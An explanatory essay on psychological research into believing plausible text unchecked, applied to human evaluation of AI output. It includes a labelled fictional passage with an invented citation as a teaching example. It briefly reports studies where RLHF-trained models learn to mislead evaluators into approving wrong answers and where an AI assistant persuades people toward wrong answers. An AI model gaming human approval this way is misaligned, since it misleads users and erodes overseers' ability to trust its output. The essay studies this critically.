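# Believing Plausible Text Without Checking It, and What This Means for Human Evaluation of AI Output

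## What it means to believe a text without checking it

People often accept what they read without checking it, especially when it sounds plausible and they know little about the subject. Psychologists have measured this habit in laboratories and philosophers have argued over whether it is a fault, but there is still no agreement on why it happens. The habit matters for AI because companies train language models (AI systems that generate text) on people's judgements of their output. A person who accepts a wrong answer because it sounds right will also rate it highly, and training then pushes the model towards more answers of that kind.

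A short example helps to keep the terms apart. The passage below is fiction, and so is the article it cites.

> The blood of the horseshoe crab turns blue in air. The colour comes from the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Harlan and Voss showed in "Cobalt-Binding Respiratory Proteins of the Horseshoe Crab" (*Journal of Invertebrate Haematology*, volume 38, 2011) that this protein holds cobalt atoms where human haemoglobin holds iron.

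The blood does turn blue, but the metal is copper. The fact is obscure enough that psychologists have used it to study how people judge unfamiliar claims, according to the review *Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020).

### Understanding, accepting and checking

Most readers understand the passage at once. They picture an animal with blue blood and a protein containing a metal, and they could name the metal if asked. Accepting the passage seems to be a further step, though this is disputed. Accepting a statement here means treating it as true in later thought or action, whether or not one has considered its truth. A reader who answers "cobalt" in a quiz the following week has accepted the claim, and so has a teacher who copies it onto a worksheet.

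In a memory check, readers compare a statement with what they already know, without looking anything up. A biologist who remembers that the protein contains copper will notice that "cobalt" is wrong. Most people don't know this, but they may know of the pigment cobalt blue, and that irrelevant association makes the false claim seem more plausible than the true one. Readers can therefore check a false statement against memory and still accept it. They may also remember nothing relevant, and can easily mistake the lack of a conflict for confirmation.

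In an outside check, the reader uses something beyond the text, such as a cited source, a search or a test run. A search for Harlan and Voss would take a minute and find neither the article nor the journal. That alone would not show that the claim is false, since true claims sometimes have bad references. The reader would have to look up the metal to find out whether the claim is true.

Outside checks also vary in how thorough they are. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 mainly as complete inventions, like the one above. In four, the main fault was a genuine identifier, such as a working link, that led to a real paper with different authors and a different title. The same fault was secondary in another 29.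 A reader who clicks such a link and sees a paper has checked outside the text, but has confirmed only that the link works.

### Plausibility, fluency and truth

Plausibility is how well a statement fits what the reader already believes, so the same sentence can be plausible to one person and absurd to another. Brashier and Marsh give examples of a false statement that seems plausible and a true one that seems implausible. Most people believe that a camel's hump stores water, although it stores fat, and many doubt the fact that an octopus has three hearts.

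A comparison in the same review shows that people find a false claim more believable when they know less about its subject. Participants found "Ojos del Salado is the highest mountain in South America" more believable than "The Nile is the longest river in South America", though both are false. People know more about the Amazon than about Aconcagua, the actual highest mountain, so only the claim about the river conflicts with something they know. Most readers likewise know nothing that conflicts with the cobalt passage.

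Fluency, the ease with which a person reads and understands a text, can change while the content stays the same. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements on a white background, either in black or in yellow, which is hard to read. Participants judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict. They judged the black ones true more often than chance, whether or not the statements were true. Ink colour has nothing to do with the facts, so the difference must come from how easy the statements were to read.

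Outside the laboratory, fluency is often a useful guide to truth. Brashier and Marsh point out that people hear the one true version of a statement (the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires) more often than any single false version. Familiar statements are easier to take in, so relying on ease will give the right answer more often than not. There is less reason to expect this with language models, because a model that writes well can also write its mistakes well. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models detect such mistakes, notes that the best current models still frequently produce fluent, confident-sounding errors.

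People who judge AI output for a study can also believe a text without checking it. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score the answers of several models over three rounds, on criteria that included correctness, relevance and consistency. The evaluators often failed to keep these criteria separate. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

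### What close reading used to catch

An early description of this problem comes from 2019, when OpenAI published samples from GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's. Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, observed that the samples looked entirely normal to anyone who skimmed them. One read like a science press release about unicorns, and another like a news story about stolen nuclear material. Closer reading revealed contradictions. The unicorns were named for their "distinctive horn" but had four horns a sentence later. In a fantasy battle, the morning mist cleared "and the day turned to dusk". In a report on the reconstruction of John F. Kennedy's brain, the tissue sample came from his chest.

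Some of Constantin's acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws. Constantin also noticed paying more attention to samples on interesting subjects. One about Spanish history was obviously absurd, while one about video games, which Constantin did not care about, seemed unobjectionable. These observations describe the lapse well, but they come from one writer and hand-picked samples, so they don't show how common it is. A skimming reader who fails to follow a paragraph tends to assume that the paragraph is sound and that they are at fault. Constantin called this "default to humility" and recommended "default to null" instead, which means treating a passage you did not understand as one you never read.

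That advice suited incoherent text. GPT-2's mistakes contradicted other sentences in the text or something every adult knows, so a reader could find them by concentrating. Current models write coherent text, and many of their errors are like the cobalt error. No sentence in the horseshoe crab passage conflicts with any other, so rereading it won't reveal that the metal is wrong. "Default to null" doesn't help either, because the reader has understood the passage. A reader can still catch a bad argument or a muddled calculation by concentrating, but needs prior knowledge or an outside check to catch a wrong fact on an unfamiliar subject.

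### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator is a person whose task is to judge the quality or correctness of AI output. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong, and gives these verdicts:

| | Judged correct | Judged wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All answers | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all outputs that evaluators judge correct, here 74%. The hit rate is the share of correct outputs that they judge correct: 54 out of 60, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they judge correct: 20 out of 40, or 50%. The approval rate follows from the other two and from how often the model is right:

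approval rate = (hit rate × share correct) + (false positive rate × share wrong)

With the numbers in the table, that is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.74.

Anyone who does not already know which answers are right can see only the approval rate. If a new version of the model reaches 82%, it may be right more often, or it may be right exactly as often as before but with more convincing wrong answers. In the first case, if 80 of its answers are now correct and the evaluator is as good as before, the evaluator approves 72 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. In the second case, if the false positive rate rises to 70%, the evaluator approves 54 correct answers and 28 wrong ones, which also makes 82. About one approved answer in eight is wrong in the first case, and about one in three in the second.

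An evaluator who approved everything would have a hit rate and a false positive rate of 100%. Verdicts are informative about correctness only to the extent that these rates differ. Psychologists therefore measure a person's tendency to answer "true" separately from their ability to tell true from false. The tendency can grow while the ability stays the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments, with models that are now old, in which longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such a change would tend to raise both the hit rate and the false positive rate.

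These rates matter even more when the verdicts are used in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers first collect ratings, often by showing people two outputs and asking which is better. Because asking people about every output would cost too much, developers use these ratings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. Developers may want correct answers, but they are training the model on predicted human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that this prediction has the same weaknesses as the raters. In one of its experiments, on a small model of the time, evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before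 RLHF and 70.2% after it.

### Three accounts of unchecked belief

According to the immediate-belief view, a reader comes away believing in the cobalt because understanding a statement includes believing it at first. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave this view, also called Spinozan after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, its modern form in 1991. He drew on experiments in which interrupted participants later remembered false statements as true. If Gilbert is right, everyone who reads the passage, including the biologist, believes it for a moment. Rejecting it takes a separate effort, which a tired or hurried reader may never make.

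The knowledge-check view contradicts this. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) argue that readers routinely test statements against relevant knowledge as they read, quickly and with little effort. On this view, the biologist rejects the statement about cobalt almost immediately, while other readers accept it because they lack the knowledge to test it.

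On the default-trust view, people believe others unless something prompts doubt, and this is usually reasonable. Brashier and Marsh argue that because most claims people meet in daily life are true, it is rational to assume a claim is true and revise that judgment when evidence turns up. By this argument, a reader who believes the false claim about cobalt followed a sound policy that happened to give the wrong result.

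The accounts differ first on whether people believe a statement before assessing it. Gilbert holds that they do, but Richter and colleagues disagree, at least for readers with the relevant knowledge. The default-trust view is compatible with either position because it concerns what people should presume, not the order of the mental steps. Truth ratings, the usual laboratory measure, do not settle the question by themselves. *Illusory implications* (2025) presents two explanations of why earlier exposure makes a statement seem truer. One is Gilbert's, and the other is that people rate the statement higher merely because it feels easier to process, with no real change in what they believe.

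They also differ over what prompts doubt, which matters to anyone who employs evaluators. If doubt requires spare attention, evaluators need time and quiet. If it requires a conflict with something the reader knows, extra time will do little for an evaluator who does not know the subject, and the employer needs one who does. If people doubt only when they have a reason to, telling evaluators how often the answers are wrong should help.

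Whether trust is a mistake depends partly on how much of what people read is false. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that about 147,000 non-existent references would enter four large collections in 2025. By August, these made up only between 0.2% and 1.9% of references, depending on the collection, so a reader who assumes that a cited paper exists will nearly always be right. Readers who trust a source are more often wrong when it is unreliable and nobody points out its errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI assistant that argued only for wrong answers still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback.

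## The view that understanding a sentence means believing it

Gilbert presented the immediate-belief view as one side of an old disagreement. René Descartes held that people understand an idea, examine it, and only then accept or reject it. Spinoza held that people accept an idea as part of understanding it and can only reject it afterwards. According to *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), both philosophers thought people ought to understand without believing, but only Descartes thought they could. According to *Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014), some historians doubt that Descartes held the view psychologists now call Cartesian, so the two names are best read as labels for two models of the mind.

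### A library that labels only its fiction

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) explains the models with a library of several million books, only a few of them fiction. The librarian could put a red label on every work of fiction and a blue label on everything else. The librarian could also label only the fiction, which saves a great deal of work, but then a new novel arrives without a label and looks like nonfiction until somebody reads it.

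Descartes' model corresponds to the library with two colours, where an idea without a label is one the person has not yet judged. In Spinoza's model, which corresponds to the library that labels only fiction, an idea the person has not judged looks exactly like one judged true.

The two libraries give different answers only about books the librarian hasn't read yet. Asked about an unread novel, the librarian with two colours would say "I don't know yet", and the other would say "nonfiction". The equivalent test in psychology is to show people a false statement and interrupt them before they finish processing it. If Descartes was right, interruption should impair people's answers about true and false statements to a similar degree. If Spinoza was right, it should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not true ones for false.

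### Invented words and an imaginary animal

In the first of the 1990 experiments, 35 students thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. They read statements on a screen, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each followed after a pause by the word "true", the word "false" or nothing. Gilbert and colleagues had invented the supposed Hopi words so that students would have to rely on the experimenters' verdict, which also left them no knowledge to test the statements against. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the verdict, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students saw the statements again as questions and could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

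| | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement, no interruption | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True statement, interruption | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False statement, no interruption | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False statement, interruption | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Interruption hardly changed the answers about true statements, but it cut correct answers about false ones from 55% to 35%. Spinoza's model predicts this asymmetry. Students also pressed the button slightly more slowly after "false" than after "true" (577 versus 537 milliseconds), as they might if rejecting a statement takes an extra step.

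The effect is smaller than the 20-percentage-point drop in correct answers, because only 12 of those points went to "true". The rest went to "no information" or "never seen". The rise in "true" answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the bottom row of the table is based on 70 answers.

Gilbert and colleagues then tested whether people could start from disbelief if they knew beforehand that something was false. Women watched videos of smiling men and were told, either before or after each one, that the smile was genuine or fake. Interrupting the women cut correct answers about the fake smiles from 65% to 35%, and advance warning made no detectable difference. The researchers took this as a sign that people cannot simply choose to start from disbelief. They had too little data to support that conclusion,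 because each of the 18 women in the analysis saw only one interrupted fake smile with an advance warning and one without.

In the last experiment, which had no interruptions or verdicts, thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, seeing each fact three times. They then judged whether sentences were true, such as "Glarks have white fur", or false, such as "Glarks have brown fur". Sometimes they had seen the same sentence about ten seconds earlier, when they were told only to read it as fast as they could. A fake eye-tracking camera discouraged them from skipping it. Reading a true sentence first raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%, while reading a false one first lowered it from 83.1% to 75.5%. By contrast, students who had already judged a sentence did better when they judged it again.

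The glark result is in one way the most interesting of the three, because the students had just learned the right answer. Merely reading the false claim that glarks have brown fur still made some of them more likely to agree with it. But three quarters of their answers were correct, so any belief that came from reading it was usually easy to reject.

### The crime reports

The 1993 experiments replaced the memory test with a decision about a person. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports aloud as the text crawled across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red. In one report the false statements made the crime worse, for instance by adding a gun, and in the other they made it milder. Half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits below the text and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison term of between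 0 and 20 years. The essayist Yudkowsky (2007), in *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*, gives the average terms:

| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements made the crime milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted readers | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Undistracted readers | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

All of these readers could see which statements were false, but those who had to look for the digit 5 still gave one criminal nearly twice the sentence of the other. They also remembered more of the false statements as true. *You can't not believe everything you read* reports a further experiment in which time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student after reading false information about the student.

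Yudkowsky concluded from this that people should be more careful about exposing themselves to unreliable information, especially while doing something else. He applied the warning even to glancing at a newspaper in the supermarket. His concern about doing something else assumes that distraction makes people more likely to believe such information, and later work casts doubt on that.

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, ran the crime-report study again in French. In one version, 74 students listened to one speaker read the true statements and another the false ones, while half the students had to count forms of the verb *avoir* as a distraction. In another version, 43 students read crawling text, much as in the 1993 study. In both versions, the false statements swayed the students' judgements of the criminals, even when the students were not distracted. Neither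 version showed a reliable difference between the distracted and undistracted groups.

The reading version is weak evidence because it was small and the distracted students got only 18% of the digit trials right, so many of them may have neglected the digit task. The listening version does not have that problem. Distraction worsened listeners' memory for every kind of statement, but it did not make them more susceptible to the false ones in particular. Yudkowsky's warning about unreliable text therefore has better support than the warning about divided attention. Evaluators of AI output cannot avoid unreliable text, because their job is to read it. Working in a quiet room may also help them less than the 1993 figures suggest.

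### The case that these are real beliefs

Most people will feel that they can consider a sentence, such as "dogs are made of paper", without believing it even for an instant. Mandelbaum, a philosopher who defends a stronger version of Gilbert's view, replies that people cannot observe their own beliefs directly. Someone asked whether they like pinto beans, for example, may have to work out the answer from having ordered them last week. If people often infer their beliefs from their behavior, the feeling of not believing something is poor evidence that they don't believe it.

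Mandelbaum instead identifies a belief by its causes and effects. Perception can cause it, it serves as a premise in reasoning, and together with a desire it leads to action. Belief also comes in degrees, so the claim is that merely considering a sentence raises a person's confidence in it enough to affect their behaviour, whether or not they notice.

By this standard, the prison terms matter more than the memory tests. Porot and Mandelbaum point out in *Belief* that readers gave shorter terms when the false details excused the crime and longer ones when the details were incriminating. The readers seem to have used the false details to decide on a punishment, in addition to misjudging statements when asked about them. Porot and Mandelbaum conclude that information accepted under distraction acts as belief because people use it as a premise in later inferences.

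A sceptic could grant this but deny that belief is automatic, since people might be following a rule of thumb, "accept what you are told", that they drop when they learn it doesn't apply. Mandelbaum answers with experiments in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters gave them invented scores, such as 24 or 7 correct out of 25, and afterwards explained that the scores meant nothing. Participants with high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and those with low scores thought they were worse. When other researchers repeated the study and gave the explanation beforehand, the scores still shaped what people thought of their own ability, even though a rule of thumb should have been easy to drop by then.

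These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people withhold belief when they have a reason to. They are also a problem for Mandelbaum, who says people failed to reject the scores because the experiment's fast pace left them too little energy. Yet when arguing against the rule of thumb, Mandelbaum says that participants in such studies had as much time as they wanted to think about their abilities. If so, Mandelbaum has to explain why they did not use it. Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that people rarely engage the rejection process at all, and do so mainly when they expect an attack on their beliefs. That would also explain the results from the undistracted students whom Pantazi and colleagues tested. But it weakens the original argument, which depended on undistracted people being able to reject what distracted people could not.

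### Belief at first reading, or a lost label

The argument from the prison terms starts from the well-supported finding that statements marked false changed people's decisions. In the French experiments, students who remembered more false statements as true also shifted their judgements more, although the correlations were modest (0.30 to 0.42).

Something other than a belief might have changed the decisions. Pantazi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who were asked whether a person was aggressive later rated that person as more aggressive, even though they had answered no. The question asserted nothing, and the word "aggressive" may have affected their impression without their reasoning from the idea that the person was aggressive. Similarly, a gun mentioned in red letters could make a crime feel more serious to a reader who, if asked, would correctly say that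 there was no gun. Mandelbaum could count this influence as a weak belief, but "thinking is believing" would then be a much milder claim than it sounds, because any thought that affected later judgement would count as a belief.

Even if the distracted readers believed the statement about the gun when they chose a prison sentence, they may not have believed it when they read it. They may have understood the statement, noted that it was false, and later remembered the gun but not the colour of the letters. In the terms used earlier, they accepted the statement, since they treated it as true in a later decision. The immediate-belief view also requires that they believed it from the start.

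Forgetting the labels can produce the same lopsided pattern as Spinoza's model. Suppose interruption makes people forget the labels on 20 of every 100 true statements and 20 of every 100 false ones, and they call a statement "true" if they remember it but not its label. They will then misjudge 20 more false statements but still be right about the 20 true ones, because "true" is the correct answer for those. The errors appear only for false statements, even though interruption has damaged memory for both kinds equally.

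The timing of the Hopi experiment fits this explanation. Students had eight seconds to read each statement and at least two more before the verdict. The tone sounded just after the verdict, so it interfered more with storing the words "true" and "false" than with reading the statement. The 1993 memory results don't help decide between the explanations, because the digit task ran only while participants read false statements, so their intact memory for the true ones shows little about distraction.

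Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and offered two replies. If students had been guessing "true" when they could not remember a statement, they should have done the same with statements they had never seen, but they called 8% of those false and only 3% true. If interruption had left them unsure, they should have hesitated, but they answered questions about interrupted statements no more slowly than questions about the others.

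Both replies are evidence against blind guessing, but neither rules out answers based on familiarity. A person who recognises "A twyrin is a doctor" without remembering the verdict may take that recognition as a sign of truth and answer quickly. An unseen statement feels unfamiliar, so people would tend to call it false. Pantazi and colleagues found this tendency in their listening experiments and gave the same explanation. Familiarity could also explain the glark result, because speed-reading "Glarks have brown fur" makes the sentence familiar ten seconds before the test. Students who had judged the sentence the first time could instead rely on their memory of the verdict.

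In the French experiments, Pantazi and colleagues also showed true and false statements one at a time in a list, each with its label printed below. Students then mistook false statements for true ones no more often than the reverse. This bias was strong only when the statements formed a story. One possible reason is that people store a separate statement together with its label, whereas a story stays coherent in memory without its labels. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that the bias probably arises after comprehension, although they did not test the mechanism directly. A defender of Spinoza could answer that the readers of the list had enough time to reject each false statement. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure belief during reading as well as afterwards.

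### Whether "false" tells the reader anything

In one of the first comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Hugo Mercier cited *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) as a refutation of Gilbert's strongest claims. Mercier is a researcher who has since argued that people are far less gullible than Gilbert supposed. The paper distinguishes statements that are informative when false from statements that are not. Learning that someone doesn't own a television tells you something about that person, but learning that someone doesn't walk barefoot to work tells you almost nothing, because hardly anybody walks to work barefoot.

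As Mandelbaum describes the experiment, participants saw faces paired with statements of both kinds, learned whether each statement was true or false, and did a distracting tone task on some trials. When the false version was uninformative, distraction made people remember false statements as true, as Gilbert had found. When the false version was informative, distraction did not have this effect. Hasson and colleagues concluded that people can consider a statement without believing it, at least if its falsehood is informative.

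Mandelbaum objects that this conclusion makes little sense as an account of reading. A reader must consider a statement to find out whether its falsehood would be informative. When first considering it, the reader either believes it or does not, without yet knowing which kind of statement it is. If people can withhold belief, Mandelbaum asks, why would they do so only for informative falsehoods?

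Mandelbaum then attributes the result to memory. A person without a television is surprising and easy to picture, perhaps in a log cabin in the woods, so participants thought about that case longer and remembered that the statement was false. Nothing comes to mind for a person who does not drink tea at breakfast. On this reading, the experiment shows which statements people remember as false but doesn't show whether they believed them at first. Mandelbaum adds that Spinoza's model is still needed to explain why people remember the dull statements as true.

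The appeal to memory is plausible, but it supports Gilbert's critics at least as much. If people forget that a statement was false when its falsehood gives them nothing to picture, the same forgetting may explain the errors in Gilbert's experiments. People could then call the statement "true" because it is familiar, without ever having believed it. Nor would readers need to know in advance which statements to believe, since the difference would arise in memory, after they had finished reading. Gilbert's first experiment is especially open to this explanation, because a student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor has learned almost nothing about twyrins.

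## The view that readers test a text against what they know

Richter and colleagues' main objection to Gilbert is that readers usually know something about the subject and can check a claim against what they know. Gilbert's experiments used invented words, an imaginary animal and fictional crimes, so they can't show how readers treat claims they can test.

### How understanding draws on knowledge

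The objection rests on a theory of reading. To understand a text, a reader builds a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes. The text supplies only part of this picture, and the reader fills in the rest from memory. Someone who reads "Mountains are high" may picture a line of peaks on the horizon, although the sentence mentions no horizon. Richter and colleagues argue that readers could not fill in such details without also noticing when the text conflicts with what they remember. They say that comparing the text with memory takes little effort because it uses only knowledge that the text brings to mind.

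They cite work by the psychologist Murray Singer, whose participants read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. The participants then answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" faster than after a story in which one event merely followed another. Apparently they had already thought of the fact that water extinguishes fire while trying to make sense of the story.

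How a reader responds to a false sentence depends on how much the reader knows. Someone who reads "Fire trucks are green" pictures a red one instead. Most people can tell that "Apple trees bloom in December" is probably false, but few could name the right weeks, so their corrected picture stays vague. A reader who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor has nothing to picture and must remember the sentence with the label "false". The theory therefore predicts the results Gilbert got with his materials, but different results for familiar facts.

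### Distraction and familiar facts

To test this, Richter and colleagues repeated Gilbert's procedure, with an interrupting tone on half the trials, but used real statements and 36 psychology students. Some statements were familiar, such as "Perfume contains scents" and the false "Soft soap is edible". Others were obscure, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" and "Toothpaste contains sulphur". In the later test the students had between 1.4 and 2.4 seconds to answer a question about each statement, and late answers counted as errors. The table gives the share of correct answers about false statements:

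| | Without the tone | With the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure false statements | 55% | 45% |
| Familiar false statements | 83% | 79% |

The tone made no detectable difference for true statements, so Gilbert's pattern appeared again for obscure statements. The four-point drop for familiar ones was not quite statistically significant, so distraction may still have had a small effect.

The researchers cite the time limits as evidence against the possibility that students believed "Soft soap is edible" for a moment and later answered correctly because they know what soap is. The shortest limit cut correct answers from 90% to 69% for familiar statements and from 59% to 31% for obscure ones. The decline was moderate only for familiar statements that the students had seen earlier, which suggests that they had already retrieved the relevant knowledge when they first read the statements.

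The timing of the tone is a more serious weakness. Each statement stayed on the screen for as long as the slowest reader in a pilot study had needed, and the screen then went blank for two seconds before the verdict and the tone. Students therefore had time to reject a familiar falsehood before anything interrupted them. The experiment shows that knowledge protects people's later answers from distraction, but it provides less evidence about whether they can reject a claim while distracted.

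In a second experiment, 38 students saw only familiar statements, without verdicts. Some had to remember whether each statement was true, and others only had to memorise the statements. Together, the groups got 82% of the test questions right, with or without the tone, and 73% for statements they had not seen before. The instruction to attend to truth made no detectable difference. Richter and colleagues take this as a sign that readers check statements whether or not they mean to. But they calculated that the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the instruction. Some of the memorising students may also have chosen to check the statements.

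### The epistemic Stroop task

Two further experiments avoided these problems by giving students a task in which truth was irrelevant. Richter and colleagues based the task on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, because they cannot help reading it. The researchers wanted to know whether people also notice involuntarily that a statement is false.

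Students watched short statements appear one word at a time and judged whether the spelling of the last word was correct. If "Soft soap is" ends with a correctly spelled "edible", the student has to answer "yes". A student who has automatically rejected the statement should already be inclined towards "no", and the conflict should slow the answer. The researchers call this an epistemic Stroop effect. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

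| | "Yes" after a true statement | "Yes" after a false statement | "No" after a true statement | "No" after a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 students, 750 ms per word | 744 | 893 | 682 | 729 |
| 37 students, 300 or 600 ms per word | 697 | 912 | 758 | 790 |

False statements slowed "yes" answers by about 150 milliseconds in one experiment and 215 in the other, but slowed "no" answers by less than 50 in both. This difference matters because an odd last word might slow any response, whereas an inclination to disagree should slow "yes" in particular. The researchers also checked that the words in the false statements were as closely associated with each other as those in the true ones. In the faster experiment, students also showed the opposite conflict, taking longer to answer "no" than "yes" after a true statement.

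This is the best evidence for the knowledge-check view. The students were inclined to reject a false statement within a second or two of reading it, although the task gave them no reason to care whether it was true. That is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's claim that rejecting a statement takes effort and that people often skip this step. The students may still have believed the statement for a moment before rejecting it, and Richter and colleagues accept that their experiments do not falsify Gilbert's model. They conclude that the model applies when readers know little about the subject.

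Nearly everybody judges the statements in these experiments correctly. On contested subjects, readers may compare a claim with a belief that is itself mistaken. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, used claims about issues such as plant-based fuels and vegan diets for children. One false claim was that German biomass could already meet the country's whole demand for fuel. Participants in two experiments (84 and 226 people) judged whether the last word of a claim was blue. They answered "yes" more slowly to false claims than to true ones when the claims went against their own position, but there was no detectable difference when the claims supported it. The statistical evidence that the effect of falsity depended on the reader's position was weak in both experiments.

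People in the larger experiment were also asked directly whether the claims were true, and their beliefs clearly influenced these answers. They accepted 47% of false claims that supported their position and 31% of those that opposed it. They also rejected 38% of true claims that opposed their position, compared with 20% of those that supported it. Lack of knowledge probably does not fully explain these errors, because on average they answered three quarters of the questions about the relevant facts correctly.

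### Plausible and implausible claims

Readers who don't know whether a claim is true usually still have some sense of how likely it is. If people believe whatever they understand, that sense should not affect the errors in Gilbert's experiment. Participants who don't retain the label "false" should take the statement to be true, however unlikely it seems.

Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. With plausible statements, participants mistook false for true more often than true for false, as Gilbert had found. With implausible statements, they more often mistook true for false. The full study appeared in 2022 as *Plausibility matters*. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, describe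 the reversal in the 2022 study as only a trend. It is therefore safer to conclude that the bias towards "true" depends on plausibility than that it reverses for implausible statements.

Ford and Nadarevic then ran their own version with 328 participants and no distraction. The statements were about the laws and customs of various countries, and few people in a pretest knew whether they were true. For example, "Dubai is the city with the most skyscrapers" is plausible but false, and "In France, you can marry a dead person" is implausible but true. Each statement stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by "true", "false" or a question mark. Later, participants said whether they had seen a statement before and, if so, what had followed it.

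The researchers had planned to measure accuracy only for statements that participants recognised. On that measure, the pattern that Vorms and colleagues had reported was too weak to be statistically significant. It did appear when the researchers counted all the statements, as Vorms and colleagues had done. Separating memory from guessing helps explain why the two measures gave different results.

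The method resembles a correction for guessing in a multiple-choice exam, where an examiner who knows how people guess can estimate how many correct answers were lucky. Ford and Nadarevic mixed new statements into the test. Participants could not remember a verdict on a statement they had never seen, so their answers to the new statements show how they guess. Statements that had appeared with a question mark gave further evidence of this.

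Their model then treats each answer as the end of a path. A participant either recognises the statement or does not, and one who recognises it either remembers the verdict or does not. Wherever memory fails, the participant guesses. The model finds the probabilities that best reproduce the whole set of answers:

| | Plausible statements | Implausible statements |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a statement marked "true" | 75% | 75% |
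| Recognised a statement marked "false" | 70% | 79% |
| Remembered the verdict "true" | 73% | 77% |
| Remembered the verdict "false" | 76% | 62% |
| Guessed "true" over "false" for a recognised statement | 54% | 29% |
| Guessed "true" over "false" for an unrecognised statement | 65% | 36% |

Together, these estimates imply that participants called about 10% of the plausible false statements "true" but only about 7% of the plausible true ones "false". The pattern was reversed for implausible statements, with about 7% of the false ones called "true" and 11% of the true ones called "false". Much of this comes from the last two rows, because people who had forgotten a verdict chose the one that seemed likely. Memory for the statements also contributed, because participants recognised plausible statements more often if the verdict had been "true" and implausible ones more often if it had been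 "false". Ford and Nadarevic have no explanation for this difference in recognition, but it accounts for the disagreement between their two measures, since only one counts a failure to recognise a statement as an error.

The guesses are a problem for the immediate-belief view. If it were right, people who recognised an implausible statement but had forgotten its verdict should have answered "true", but they did so only 29% of the time. An earlier study, *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024), also suggests that people adapt their guesses to their circumstances. It varied how many of the claims were presented as true. Ford and Nadarevic report that participants were better at identifying the more common verdict, whether that was "true" or "false", and that this too came from guessing.

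The knowledge-check view gets more limited support. Participants were better at remembering that an implausible statement was true than that it was false, as if they had expected it to be false and were surprised. But learning that a plausible statement was false, which should also have been surprising, made little difference to memory. Participants made their guesses at the end of the experiment, so they may have judged plausibility only then, and not when they first read the statements. Neither study measured what participants believed while reading.

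### Vigilance towards what others say

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and several colleagues argue more broadly that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so easily that listening would stop being worthwhile, and communication would break down. Since people still listen to each other, they must have some way of filtering what they hear.

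On this account, people consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, and they notice when a claim conflicts with what they already believe. When it does, a listener who trusts the speaker enough may change the old belief instead of rejecting the claim. The check for conflicts is close to the one that Richter and colleagues describe. They too suggest that it may have evolved together with language, partly as a way to detect people who break the rule against saying false things.

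The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect some filter but does not show how well it works in a given case. A listener who knows neither the speaker nor the subject has little basis for judging a claim. A filter that evolved for conversation also may not be good at catching errors in a language model's writing.

### Where memory checks fail

Readers who lack the relevant knowledge do not reject a plausible falsehood. Richter and colleagues give the example of lay people reading medical information, who cannot test a claim such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". Most readers of the horseshoe crab passage also lack the knowledge to test it.

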